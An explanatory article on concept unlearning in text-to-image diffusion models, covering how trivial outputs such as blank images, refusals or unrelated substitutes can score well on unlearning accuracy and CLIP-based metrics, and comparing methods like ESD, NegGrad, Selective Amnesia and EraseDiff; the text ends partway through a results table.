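# Trivial solutions in unlearning for image generators: blank images, refusal messages and substitution

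## What an image generator should do after it has been made to forget a concept

Concept unlearning, also called concept erasure, means changing a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. The concept can be an object, a real person, an artist's style or a kind of content such as nudity. *ACE* (2025), which introduces one unlearning method, adds to this definition that the change must avoid retraining the model from scratch and must preserve as much as possible of its ability to draw everything else. The usual motives are copyright, privacy and safety.

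It is easy to make an image generator stop drawing a concept if nothing else is required of it. A generator that returns a black frame, random noise, a printed refusal or a picture of a harbour whenever a prompt names apples will never draw an apple. These outputs are trivial solutions because they omit the target concept but fail to meet the other expectations people have of unlearning. Whether a given output is trivial depends on what the model should have drawn instead, which is hard to say for some prompts.

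### How a diffusion model turns noise and a prompt into a picture

Most research on concept unlearning is about text-to-image diffusion models, very often versions of Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download. All the experiments in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) still use version 1.4, released in 2022.

Such a model has three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. A denoiser, the neural network that does most of the computation, takes a noisy image and estimates which part is noise. A decoder turns the denoiser's final result, a compressed image, into pixels.

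To train the denoiser, developers add a known amount of random noise to a captioned picture and have the network predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. They do this for a great many pictures and at every level of noise, up to pure noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the denoiser to estimate the noise, and subtracts some of it. It repeats this cycle 30 times in the 2026 experiments. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, so a prompt corresponds to a range of pictures rather than a single correct one.

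The prompt enters through the denoiser's cross-attention layers, in which each region of the half-finished image draws on the vectors of the words that bear on it. *Receler* (2023) places its erasing modules directly behind these layers for that reason. A further device makes the prompt count for more. At each step the denoiser predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it. Write x for the noisy image, c for the prompt, and ε(x, c) and ε(x) for the two predictions. The difference between them is the prompt's own contribution, and the program exaggerates it:

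guided prediction = ε(x) + s · [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

Researchers call this classifier-free guidance. With s = 1 the prompt has its ordinary effect; the experiments just mentioned use s = 7.5.

### What unlearning changes

One of the best-known early methods turns this formula round. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy to match this target:

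target = ε₀(x) − η · [ε₀(x, c) − ε₀(x)]

Here ε₀ is the frozen model's prediction, c is now the name of the concept, and η sets the strength. The ESD target subtracts the concept's contribution, which guidance would add. Training needs only the concept's name, without any pictures, and reduces the squared distance between this target and the edited copy's prediction for c.

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) describes two variants of ESD. ESD-x retrains only the cross-attention layers and suits concepts that appear only when a prompt names them, such as an artist's style. ESD-u retrains the other layers and suits content such as nudity, which should not appear whatever the prompt.

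The ESD target pushes the model away from the concept but doesn't specify what the model should move towards. If the concept is "apple", the training doesn't involve tables, so nothing in the objective helps preserve the table in a prompt about an apple on a table.

Other methods do specify what should replace the target concept. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) describes edits to cross-attention that map the internal vectors of the target's name to those of a neutral surrogate, often called an anchor concept. After such an edit, "apple" might act like "fruit" or like an empty phrase. Unified Concept Editing, which *ACE* summarises, makes such edits without training, by solving an equation for the new weights. CARE, the method of *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes only during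 generation.

Sarwar and colleagues write the general objective as a sum of two terms. The first weakens the model's response to the material it should forget, and the second protects its performance on everything retained. The second term is multiplied by λ, which sets how much retention counts relative to forgetting. Ruining the model's output can reduce the first term, so it matters exactly what the second term protects.

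### Forgetting and preservation

A June 2025 taxonomy of unlearning tasks is unusually explicit about what the edited model should do. It requires both forgetting and preservation. In its notation, M is the original model and M_u is the unlearned one. A prompt that names the target has the form S ⊕ t, where t is the target and S is the remainder. In "a red apple on the table", t is "apple" and S is the table. The word "red" is also removed because it describes only the apple.

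Forgetting requires that images from the unlearned model M_u contain nothing of the target concept t. In the taxonomy, an ideal model meets this requirement for every prompt. If t is apples, for example, even the prompt "a bowl of fruit" should not produce an image with apples in it.

Preservation applies both across prompts and within a single picture. When a prompt is unrelated to the forgotten concept t, the unlearned model M_u should behave as the original model M does, so a request for a bicycle should give the same sort of bicycle as before. Within a single picture, everything in S should remain, including the table.

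A black frame counts as a failure because of the second level. Without that level, a generator that blacks out every apple prompt but still draws bicycles well would satisfy both requirements. Common practice roughly leaves it out. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) divides evaluation into erasure success and model fidelity, where fidelity means that the model can still generate the content nobody meant to erase.

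Nearly all of this work uses two measures, CLIP score and FID. CLIP is a model that converts images and texts into vectors in one shared space, and the CLIP score of an image and a text is the similarity of their vectors. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features that a recognition network extracts from them. A lower value means that the sets are more alike. Because FID compares sets, it cannot be used to evaluate a single image.

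*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* uses CLIP score and FID in the standard way in a test that erases cartoon characters such as Snoopy and Mickey. It counts a lower CLIP score for the erased character as stronger erasure, and a lower FID on other subjects, such as Pikachu or a dog, as better preservation. Neither metric measures whether the model keeps the rest of a scene in which Snoopy was supposed to appear.

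### Five possible outputs for "a red apple on the table"

The same taxonomy lists five possible outputs for a prompt that names the target, labeled Expectation, Default, NULL, Replace and Any.

An image generator that has been made to forget apples should produce the original picture with only the apple changed. The apple can be missing or replaced by a pear, but the table, light and background should stay the same. More than one picture can meet both requirements, removing the apple and preserving the rest.

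The option called Default returns a placeholder chosen in advance, such as a black image. This always meets the forgetting requirement, but it also removes everything else the prompt asked for, such as a table. Its designers call it easy to configure but trivial.

NULL is what the original model draws for S alone, in this case "a table". It will usually show a table and no apple, but it isn't guaranteed to meet either requirement. An apple can still appear, because the original model can draw apples and tables sometimes have fruit on them. The table also need not resemble the one in the first picture.

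Replace is what the original model draws when something else takes the target's place in the prompt, such as "a red cup on the table". The apple is explicitly out, so the output meets the forgetting requirement. It meets the preservation requirement only loosely: there should be a table, though again perhaps a different one. (The definition also admits real photographs that have nothing to do with the target, and those may contain no table at all.)

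Any is any picture without an apple, a harbour at night for example. It satisfies forgetting and makes no attempt at preservation.

Under the taxonomy, only Expectation fully succeeds. That seems too strict in one respect. Judging whether the rest of a picture has been preserved requires the original, which a user of the unlearned model never sees. Someone who types "a red apple on the table" and gets a table with a cup on it cannot tell that the wood grain has changed, and has no reason to care. The taxonomy's designers could not produce Expectation images reliably either. For their test dataset, they instead used reference images generated from prompts modified in the manner of NULL and Replace. The gap between Expectation and a good Replace image is therefore partly a matter of taste. This argument does not excuse Default and Any, because their images lose the table too.

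### Why the right output depends on the target

What counts as Expectation depends on the kind of target, which the taxonomy classifies by two properties. A target is global if it fills roughly the whole image and local if it occupies only part of it; a threshold on its share of the image can be used to distinguish the two. A target is concrete if it is a thing and abstract if it is a quality or condition. The taxonomy includes an example, an expected output and a trivial solution for each of the four combinations.

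| Type of target | Prompt | Expected output | Trivial solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global, abstract | A man walking through wheat fields, in the style of Van Gogh | The same scene, realistic or in some other style | A message that the model cannot generate Van Gogh's style |
| Global, concrete | Blue oceans | A default image: a solid colour or random noise | A message that the model cannot generate oceans |
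| Local, abstract | A naked person playing on a beach | A clothed person playing on a beach | A message that the model cannot generate nudity |
| Local, concrete | A red apple on the table | The table alone, or the table with another object | A message that the model cannot generate apples |

The table is the same in the preprint and in the copy that the lead author keeps online.

Its second row lists a solid colour or random noise as the correct output for "blue oceans", although the designers dismiss a black image as trivial when discussing the five outputs. The two judgements are compatible because they concern different remainders. Removing the ocean from "blue oceans" leaves S empty, so there is nothing to preserve. In the accompanying text's example of a ship on the ocean, the ocean must go but the ship must remain against some other background, so a grey rectangle would fail, just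 as it does for the apple. Even for a global, concrete concept, then, a blank image is acceptable only if the prompt contains nothing else. An evaluator has to read the prompt to decide whether a blank frame is a defect, because a test that only looks for oceans cannot distinguish the two cases.

The last column lists a refusal message as trivial for every type. The designers object that a refusal is an over-simplified answer that throws away detail. That objection is fair for the wheat fields, the beach and the table. It is much weaker for "blue oceans", because a grey rectangle holds no more detail than a sentence, and the user at least learns from the sentence what happened. When S is empty, the requirements of forgetting and preservation give no reason to prefer noise to a refusal, so the preference must come from somewhere else, perhaps from the idea that an image generator should always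 return an image.

The text also describes a trivial solution that the table omits, which is to replace the target indiscriminately with any unrelated element. The designers think this would confuse users. But they accept "the table with another object" as an expected output for the apple, so substitution itself cannot be the problem. The difference seems to be whether the swap leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

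For styles, the taxonomy assumes that a style transforms a real scene, so removing the style recovers the scene. The designers admit that this is a simplification, and it is unclear what scene would remain if the style were removed from an abstract painting.

Local, abstract targets are harder to remove cleanly when the quality is closely tied to the thing that has it. A model can easily remove whiteness from a dog by changing the color of the coat and keeping the animal, its pose and the background. Nudity belongs only to people, so a crude edit can remove the person along with it. That output would pass a nudity detector but fail on preservation.

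When the target is local and concrete, the difficulty is deciding how much of the image to change. Turning a church by a river into something else requires knowing which features make it a church. The designers concede that people will disagree about this and that the answer may change over time.

### The older standard: a model that never saw the data

Unlearning grew largely out of data protection law, especially the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Researchers often take this right to cover models trained on a person's data, though that is still disputed. The original goal was a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on certain records.

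Sarwar and colleagues give the formal version. Let D be the training data, D_f the part to forget, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. Then the requirement is

A(D without D_f) ≈ U(A(D), D, D_f)

The left side is a model trained from scratch on the remaining data, and the right side is the original model after unlearning. Both procedures involve chance, so the sign ≈ compares probability distributions over the models' parameters and outputs. A stricter form limits the difference with two small numbers. For any set of outcomes, the two probabilities may differ by no more than a factor close to one, set by the first number, plus a small allowance, which is the second. If both numbers are zero, the distributions match exactly.

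The retrained-model standard differs from forgetting and preservation, as blank images show. Suppose developers deleted every picture of an ocean from the training data and trained the model again. Given the prompt "blue oceans", the new model would presumably draw something blue, perhaps a lake or a sky, because it had rarely seen the word "oceans" in training. Nothing in its training would have taught it to return a solid rectangle or a refusal message. Under this standard, the placeholder is therefore wrong even in the one case where the 2025 taxonomy prescribes it.

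Researchers often call retraining the "gold standard". *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) puts the phrase in quotation marks, partly because retraining a large model is often prohibitively expensive. The deeper objection is that deleting data does not guarantee anything about outputs. A developer could remove all in-copyright images of Spiderman, retrain, and still get a figure much like Spiderman, because the model generalises from the remaining data. That model would match the retrained standard perfectly, because it is the retrained model, but it would fail the forgetting requirement.

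It is also unclear which data to delete. Photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween may or may not count as images of Spiderman. A cautious developer who removes comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form will probably get rid of Spiderman, but also of much that should have been kept. Bogen and colleagues note that unlearning can always be made "effective" by removing so much that the model produces nothing useful, but they doubt that this should count as success, since it is no longer targeted. A generator that returns a black frame for every apple prompt is a milder case of the same problem.

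These objections rest on a distinction between removal and suppression. Bogen and colleagues use "removal" for eliminating the influence of particular training data and "suppression" for keeping content out of a model's outputs. They observe that most unlearning methods for generative AI only suppress content. For image generators, it helps to use "removal" slightly more broadly, to mean taking away the model's ability to produce the concept by any means.

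Evaluators usually test forgetting by giving the model prompts and inspecting the pictures, which shows only whether the model suppresses the concept. Even a model that produces a flawless Expectation image, with the apple gone and the table intact, may still be able to draw the apple under another prompt or after a little further training. Suppression may be enough for a company that wants its product to stop generating a cartoon character. It does much less for a person who has asked for their photographs to be deleted, because that request concerns the training data and may have nothing to do with the model's output.

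## Why a score for absence rewards empty images

To measure forgetting, evaluators usually generate a batch of images from prompts that name the target and run a detector over them. The detector is a separate recognition model that decides whether each image contains the target. Its answers give the unlearning accuracy, or UA:

UA = 1 − (images in which the detector finds the target) ÷ (all images generated from the target prompts)

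*UNLEARNCANVAS* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) defined UA this way for a benchmark of 60 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula.

Suppose a model returns a black frame for every prompt. A detector finds no apples in 1,000 black frames, so the fraction is zero and UA is 100%. UA does not depend on what the images show instead of apples. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about black images and reports perfect scores measured on badly damaged models.

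An unedited model can also score above zero. Wang and colleagues' had a UA of 9.2% for snakes, 6.2% for fish and 4.4% for trees. Their classifier picks one label per image, and its list for snakes includes "cobra" and "python", so it may have labelled some snakes with a more specific name.

The terminology varies between papers. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) calls the same quantity the erasure rate. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) uses "UA" for the opposite quantity, the share of images that the classifier assigns to the forgotten class, so a lower UA is better in that paper.

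### Four reasons for the same answer

A detector may report no apple in an image for any of these reasons:

- The model drew the table without the apple, or with a cup in its place.
- The image is empty: a black frame, noise or a shapeless texture.
- The model drew something unrelated, such as a harbour.
- The apple is there, and the detector missed it.

UA counts all four as success, though only the table without the apple is what unlearning is meant to achieve.

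Many classifiers have no label for "nothing recognisable". The object classifier in *UNLEARNCANVAS* assigns every image one of 20 object labels. After unlearning with ESD, which specifies no replacement for the target, images often had no clear object and looked like waves or foliage. The classifier mostly labelled them "Sea" or "Trees", which counted as successful unlearning for most targets. When the target was the sea, ESD's score was relatively low, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the images still resembled waves. So an image without content can pass or fail depending on which label the classifier assigns.

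### How often detectors miss the target

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, the paper that also contains the taxonomy described earlier, measured how often common detectors make mistakes. They used four targets: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. For each, they collected images from three sources:

- real images from the datasets behind the detectors, such as ImageNet photographs;
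- images from LAION, the web collection that supplied Stable Diffusion's training data;
- images that the original, unedited Stable Diffusion generated.

Each test set had equally many images with and without the target. For nudity, the generated set had 4,000 of each.

Recall is the share of target-containing images that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged images that contain the target. Low recall inflates UA because every target the detector misses counts as forgotten.

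Among the detectors, NudeNet detects exposed body parts, Q16 uses CLIP to classify images as harmful or harmless, and ResNet-50 assigns each image to one of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Detector and target | Recall, real images | Recall, LAION | Recall, generated images | Precision, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet, nudity | 49.89 | 51.07 | 56.86 | 99.58 |
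| Q16, nudity | 38.74 | 23.30 | 5.78 | 88.38 |
| ResNet-50, parachute | 98.00 | 83.50 | 70.20 | 99.86 |
| ResNet-50, church | 74.00 | 56.20 | 75.80 | 100.00 |

Precision on generated images is high, so nearly all the errors are misses. NudeNet misses more than 40% of generated images of nudity, and Q16 misses about 94%. The comparison is a little unfair to Q16 because, as Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, it was trained on inappropriate content in general, not nudity specifically.

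The generated images seem to be labelled according to their prompts, so some of NudeNet's "misses" could be images in which Stable Diffusion drew no nudity. A manual check suggests that this explains only some of the misses. Liu and colleagues picked 300 easily recognisable nude images from each source, and NudeNet found at least one exposed body part in 73.33% of the generated images, 68% of the real ones and 58% of those from LAION.

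ResNet-50 does better, but it still misses about a quarter of generated churches and three in ten generated parachutes. Its recall for parachutes falls from real photographs to LAION images to generated images, as expected if the detector works best on images like those it was trained on. Its recall for churches doesn't follow this pattern and is lowest on LAION images.

For artistic styles, evaluators commonly use a classifier trained on WikiArt, a collection of paintings. Liu and colleagues found that it did well on WikiArt and poorly on both other sources, except in precision. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar gap: a WikiArt classifier identified the right style for 85.4% of the original test images but only 56.7% of generated ones. Some of that gap may come from the generator, because a poor imitation of a Monet is hard to recognise as one. As a workaround, *Robust Concept Erasure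 in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* uses a looser rule, counting a style as present if it is among the classifier's ten most likely labels.

Liu and colleagues also tested two measures based on CLIP. For the CLIP score, they generated images with and without the target word in the prompt and scored each image against both versions of the prompt. For nudity and Van Gogh's style, the scores of the four image-prompt combinations overlapped substantially, so no cut-off could reliably show whether an image contained the target. The overlap is not very surprising, because "A nude girl playing by the lake" and "a girl playing by the lake" differ by one word, and the girl and the lake contribute to the score in both cases.

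The other measure, CLIP accuracy, compares an image with two phrases, such as "church" and "bird", and picks the closer match. It was right at least 98.5% of the time for churches and parachutes. For nudity, the phrases were "nude" and "properly dressed", and accuracy on generated images was only 77.92%. Here the errors were mostly in the opposite direction. Recall was 99.40%, but precision was 69.54%, which means the measure wrongly flagged about 44% of the images without nudity.

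### A worked example

Let p be the share of images that really contain the target, r the detector's recall and f its false-alarm rate, meaning the share of clean images that it flags. Then

reported share = p · r + (1 − p) · f

and UA is one minus the reported share. Suppose that 30% of an edited model's images still show nudity, so the true UA is 70%. Ignoring false alarms, NudeNet would report 0.30 × 56.86%, or about 17%, and Q16 would report 0.30 × 5.78%, or under 2%. The model would get a UA of 83% from NudeNet and 98% from Q16.

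Because the test sets were balanced, the false-alarm rates can be calculated from recall and precision. They are about 0.2% for NudeNet and 0.8% for Q16, and including them changes the reported shares only slightly, to 17.2% and 2.3%. False alarms have a large effect on CLIP accuracy, which would be about 60%, giving the same images a UA of 40%.

These figures assume that the detectors behave the same way on an edited model's images as on the original model's, which may not be true. Half-suppressed nudity may be harder to detect. False alarms can also be much more common than in this test, where the clean images came from prompts such as the girl by the lake. *TEA* (2026) used prompts designed to provoke nudity and ran two detectors on the same images from FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator. Before any unlearning, NudeNet flagged 67.90% of the images, while LlavaGuard, which checks the whole image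 against a safety policy, flagged 11.50%. After unlearning, the people in the images that NudeNet still flagged were clothed, and their bare shoulders, midriffs and upper chests had triggered the detector. On such prompts, NudeNet may understate how well unlearning worked rather than overstate it.

NudeNet's results also depend on the minimum confidence evaluators require for a detection and which body parts they count. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* sets this threshold at 0.45, while Kil and colleagues set it at 0.8 to reduce false alarms. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses 0.6 and counts exposed feet, armpits and bellies, so a clothed but barefoot person could count as nude. Raising the threshold can raise UA but never lower it for the same images. NudeNet scores from papers with different settings are therefore not comparable.

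### What a better classifier repairs

Liu and colleagues built a replacement called MultClf. CLIP's image encoder turns each image into a list of features, and four small classifiers, one per target, use those features to predict whether the target is present. They trained only the classifiers, on images from all three sources. For nudity, the training data included 16,000 generated images with nudity and 16,000 without.

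This largely solves the problem of missed targets, at least on the test data. On generated images, recall is 98.98% for nudity, 99.00% for Van Gogh's style and 99.40% for churches. In the worked example, MultClf would give about 30%, which is correct. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) has since used these classifiers to measure what it calls the forgetting success rate.

However, the generated images in MultClf's training and test sets all came from the original model, while MultClf is meant for judging images from edited models. Liu and colleagues blame the older detectors' failures on this kind of mismatch between training and test images. MultClf also covers only four targets, and each new one needs fresh data and another small classifier. Good detectors for ordinary objects can take less work. Wang and colleagues used CLIP with a fixed list of 65 labels and, in a check on 500 images of five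 targets, found 97.0% recall and 0.55% false alarms.

But even a perfect detector would not fix the scoring of empty or unrelated images. With such a detector, r is 1 and f is 0, so UA is exactly 1 − p. For a model that returns only black frames, p is 0 and UA is 100%. The detector has made no mistake, since there is no apple in a black frame, or in the harbour image.

MultClf labels each target either present or absent. Its church classifier was trained to distinguish churches from images without them, including generated scenes with a bird, a chair or a motorcycle in the church's place. Liu and colleagues list no collection of blank or noisy images among its sources, so its label for noise is hard to predict. "Absent" would reward the noise, while "present" would wrongly suggest that the image generator had drawn a church. A training method that rewards absence can reward noise in the same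 way.

A third answer besides "present" and "absent" would help. Kil and colleagues used a model that understands both images and text to sort pictures into four categories. For nudity, the category "NotRelevant" means that no person is visible. NudeNet flagged only 8.9% of one edited model's images, but the sorting model put 45.6% in "NotRelevant". That category still mixes noise with good pictures of something else. Liu and colleagues instead leave the problem of empty images to separate measures of preservation.

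### Why a low CLIP score is ambiguous

Some evaluations don't use a detector. They use CLIP to compare the image with the target's name or the full prompt, and treat a low score as a sign of erasure, as in the Snoopy test described earlier. The score should fall when a model draws the table without the apple. But it also falls when the model draws noise, and probably further, because the correct edit still matches the word "table" and noise doesn't. If a lower score counts as better, noise can outrank the correct edit.

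Damage alone can lower the CLIP score a lot. Komaei Koma and colleagues measured scores on neutral prompts that did not mention nudity, the concept to be removed. The original model scored 0.247, and one badly damaged model scored 0.140. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) multiplied its scores by 100 and found a similar fall on ordinary captions, from 31.6 to about 22, in two models that had collapsed after editing. Since none of these prompts mentioned the target concept, removing it cannot explain the falls.

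In one comparison in *TILDE* (2026), CLIP scores on the forgotten concept barely distinguished two methods, at 23.5 and 23.4. Their accuracy on general concepts that the models should have kept was 35% and 88%, respectively.

Checking neutral prompts as well, as these studies do, reveals when a model has broken down on all prompts. But a model that produces black images only for apple prompts would go undetected, because its CLIP scores would look like those of a precise edit.

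## Blank, noisy and collapsed images

An unlearned model can return an image without content for two reasons. Some developers deliberately train the model to produce noise or a scrambled picture whenever a prompt names the target. In other models, training meant to weaken one concept has also damaged features that the model needs for everything else. Black frames can also come from filters outside the model, which often return them for rejected prompts, as *SafeGuider* (2025) notes. An evaluator has to try other prompts to tell a deliberate blank from a broken model.

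### Running the training backwards

The most direct way to make a model forget some images is to reverse its training on them. Ordinary training reduces the squared error in the model's noise predictions. The method called NegGrad increases that error on the images to be forgotten. *ReTrack* (2025) describes this as gradient ascent, which is the same as minimising

−‖ε − ε(x)‖²

where ε is the noise really added and ε(x) is the model's prediction for the noisy image x.

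Ordinary training has a natural stopping point because a squared error can't fall below zero. The gradient with respect to the prediction is 2[ε(x) − ε], so corrections shrink as the error does. NegGrad reverses this gradient to increase the error, so the updates grow as the prediction gets worse. A prediction that is wrong by ten units gets ten times the gradient of one that is wrong by one unit. *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that the gradient of such a term can explode. As a remedy, it keeps the forgetting gradient at about 10% of the size of the gradient that protects the remaining images.

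The damage spreads because the model processes forgotten and retained images with the same weights. *BEND* (2026) uses this to explain why quality on the retained images collapses under NegGrad, whose loss has no lower bound and no term for those images.

Wu, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models*, used NegGrad to try to make a small diffusion model forget airplanes. The model was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. FID on the other nine classes rose from 9.63 to 76.73, and a measure of how realistic the pictures were fell from 0.40 to 0.08. Yet when the model was asked for airplanes, a classifier still gave its pictures an average probability of 0.61 of being airplanes, down from 0.97. The model had lost most of its ability to draw the other classes before it had forgotten airplanes.

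The problem also occurs outside diffusion models. In *Selective Amnesia*, Heng and Soh (2023) used a variational autoencoder, an older kind of image generator, trained on handwritten digits. They trained it to make zeros less likely while replaying examples of the other digits to protect them. The model still drew zeros, and the other digits became much worse.

### Noise as a destination

Several methods avoid this runaway loss by training the model to produce a specific output instead of the target, which gives training an endpoint again. Noise is an obvious candidate because it is easy to generate and looks nothing like a natural image.

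Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models*, worked with models that complete pictures. The input is an image with part of it missing, such as a square cut from the centre, and the model fills in the gap. An encoder E turns the incomplete image into a vector, and a decoder turns the vector into a full picture. Li and colleagues retrain only the encoder, by minimising

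‖E(T(x_r)) − E₀(T(x_r))‖ + α · ‖E(T(x_f)) − E₀(T(n))‖

Here T removes part of an image, E₀ is the frozen original encoder, x_r is an image to retain, x_f is an image to forget and n is Gaussian noise. The first term keeps the vectors for retained images where they were. The second moves the vector for a forgotten image to the one the original encoder gives for noise with the same part removed. The decoder is unchanged, so given this vector it completes the image with something close to noise. The weight α is 0.25 by default.

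In the main test, the models had to forget 100 ImageNet classes and retain another 100. With a large square missing from the centre, the diffusion model's FID rose only from 12.2 to 13.4 on retained images, but from 14.6 to 107.9 on forgotten ones. Li and colleagues also tried maximising the loss on the forgotten images, with some regularisation to protect the retained ones. This damaged the retained images more (FID 34.1) and produced less forgetting (FID 45.7). Maximising the loss worked much better in VQ-GAN, a second type of model. It raised FID on forgotten images to 115.2, further than the noise method did, and raised FID on retained images only from 14.4 to 16.9. A loss without a lower bound therefore doesn't always do severe damage to a model. The outcome probably depends heavily on the architecture and on when the developer stops training.

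Li and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for choosing Gaussian noise. They want to maximize the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distribution of outputs for forgotten images and that of the real images, but it can be infinite. So they consider only distributions with the same mean and covariance as the real images, and state that the Gaussian is the furthest of these.

This can't be right in general. If the real images themselves followed a Gaussian distribution, their divergence from the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance would be zero, and the claim would imply that no other candidate could be further away than that, which is absurd. The Gaussian does have the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so it is the most random choice, but not necessarily the most distant. The method still works because it needs only a fixed target, which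 doesn't have to be the furthest one.

### The same idea in Selective Amnesia and EraseDiff

Heng and Soh replace the failed objective with one that also has a definite destination. Selective Amnesia, their method, maximises the sum of three terms:

log p(surrogate images | target) − λ · Σ (F_i / 2)(θ_i − θ_i*)² + log p(replayed images | other concepts)

The first term raises the likelihood of chosen surrogate images when the prompt is the target. The second penalizes changes to the weights, where θ_i is the new value of a weight and θ_i* is the original. F_i measures how sensitive the output is to that weight, so changes to important weights are penalized more. The third term trains the model on pictures of other concepts that it generated before the edit. Diffusion models don't give exact likelihoods, so the training uses a lower bound on them.

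Heng and Soh prove that fitting the surrogate images perfectly can't make the real target images more likely than they were before. The real images become less likely the more the surrogate differs from them. This favours noise as the surrogate, and for digits and small photographs they used images with independent random pixel values.

The results were good by the paper's measures. The classifier's probability fell from 96.7% to 5.8% for the digit zero and from 97.9% to 15.6% for CIFAR-10 airplanes. FID on the other CIFAR-10 classes improved slightly, from 9.67 to 9.08, though the images became somewhat less diverse.

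One of these measures was the classifier's entropy, which is higher when the classifier spreads its probability more evenly over the ten classes. The maximum is 2.30, and the edited digit model reached 2.19. Entropy is a sensible check on whether the model learned to produce noise, but a poor general measure of forgetting. If a model produced a sharp picture of a dog when prompted for an airplane, the entropy would be low, even though the airplane would be just as absent as it is from noise.

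The experiments also show that a definite target isn't enough to prevent collapse. When Heng and Soh left out the replayed images, FID on CIFAR-10 rose to 126 and the airplane probability was still 0.737. The target was noise both with and without replay, so the difference came from the terms that protect everything else.

EraseDiff, the method that Wu and colleagues introduced, trains the denoiser on images to be forgotten with this loss:

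‖ε_f − ε(x, c)‖²

The prompt c names the target, and ε_f is a false value for the noise in the image. Usually ε_f is what the model would predict for some other prompt, although the stated aim of stopping the model from generating meaningful images for the target suggests that it should produce noisy images. To erase nudity from Stable Diffusion, Wu and colleagues used the prediction for "a photo of pokemon", so their edited model was supposed to draw Pokémon rather than a blank image.

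EraseDiff also tests random noise as ε_f on CIFAR-10, following Heng and Soh. Heng and Soh train the model to reproduce images of noise, whereas EraseDiff replaces the correct prediction with noise. A model can't predict a random value unrelated to its input, so under a squared error its best answer is the average, which is the same number for every pixel. The model then stops predicting the noise in the half-finished image, and the generation process no longer removes that noise. This version and one that used another class as the false answer forgot airplanes about equally well, with classifier probabilities of 0.22 and 0.24.

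EraseDiff uses updates meant to both forget the target content and preserve other content. At each step, it briefly trains a copy of the model on the forgetting loss alone to estimate how low that loss can go. It then updates the real model with the gradient of the ordinary training loss on retained data, adding only as much of the forgetting gradient as is needed to move the forgetting loss towards that estimate. If the retained-data gradient already reduces the forgetting loss enough, it adds none.

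Wu and colleagues prove that the procedure, once it settles, reaches a point where neither loss can improve without making the other worse. This doesn't guarantee good images. A model that has forgotten the target completely and draws everything else badly can be at such a point, if every repair would bring back a little of the target.

### A scrambled picture in Stable Diffusion

When Heng and Soh moved to Stable Diffusion, they stopped using noise as the training target and used substitute images instead, such as pictures of clothed people in place of nudity. But a contentless target can also work on Stable Diffusion. *Degeneration-Tuning* (Ni, Wei and colleagues, 2023) used one for version 1.5.

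One unlearning method starts with 800 to 1,000 pictures of the target, such as Spider-Man, generated by the model itself. It cuts each picture along a 16 × 16 grid and shuffles the pieces at random. It then fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way to produce these mosaics when the prompt names Spider-Man. The training set also includes an equal number of intact pictures that the model generated from an empty prompt.

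The reason for shuffling lies in how diffusion models generate images. They form the broad shapes first, guided largely by the prompt, and add fine detail later. A shuffled image keeps much of the fine detail but loses the broad shapes, so training on it disrupts the stage at which Spider-Man would appear. On 30,000 ordinary captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, FID rose only from 12.61 to 13.04. By that measure, Ni and colleagues made one concept unreadable with little harm to the rest, though a wider comparison shows the limits of FID.

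### What happened to seventeen edited models

Komaei Koma and colleagues compared 17 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 edited to remove nudity. These were made with 16 methods, one of which, ResAlign, had two versions, one favouring utility and the other safety. The researchers measured unlearning accuracy on 200 prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The original model scored 0%.

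They then had ChatGPT remove the nudity from each prompt, so that "a naked man" became "a man", and used a visual question-answering model to score how well the new images matched these neutral prompts. They used T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval to test whether the models could still combine the parts of a prompt, such as by giving each object the right colour, drawing the right number of things, or placing one object to the left of another. They computed FID using 10,000 COCO captions.

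The table gives scores for the original model. For the edited models, it gives percentage changes in every metric except accuracy and FID. Komaei Koma and colleagues ran GenEval on only 12 of the edited models.

| Model | Unlearning accuracy | Neutral prompts | FID | T2I-CompBench++ | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 0.273 | 17.87 | 0.321 | 0.459 |
| ResAlign, utility | 100.0% | −11.4% | 18.49 | −2.8% | – |
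| ResAlign, safety | 100.0% | −41.4% | 18.66 | −5.7% | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 100.0% | −64.5% | 18.48 | −36.6% | −10.2% |
| SalUn | 100.0% | −74.4% | 22.97 | −48.2% | −70.2% |
| Scissorhands | 100.0% | −80.6% | 49.49 | −63.2% | −96.5% |
| EraseDiff | 100.0% | −92.7% | 73.11 | −83.7% | −96.5% |
| ACE | 99.5% | −14.7% | 18.34 | 0.0% | +1.5% |
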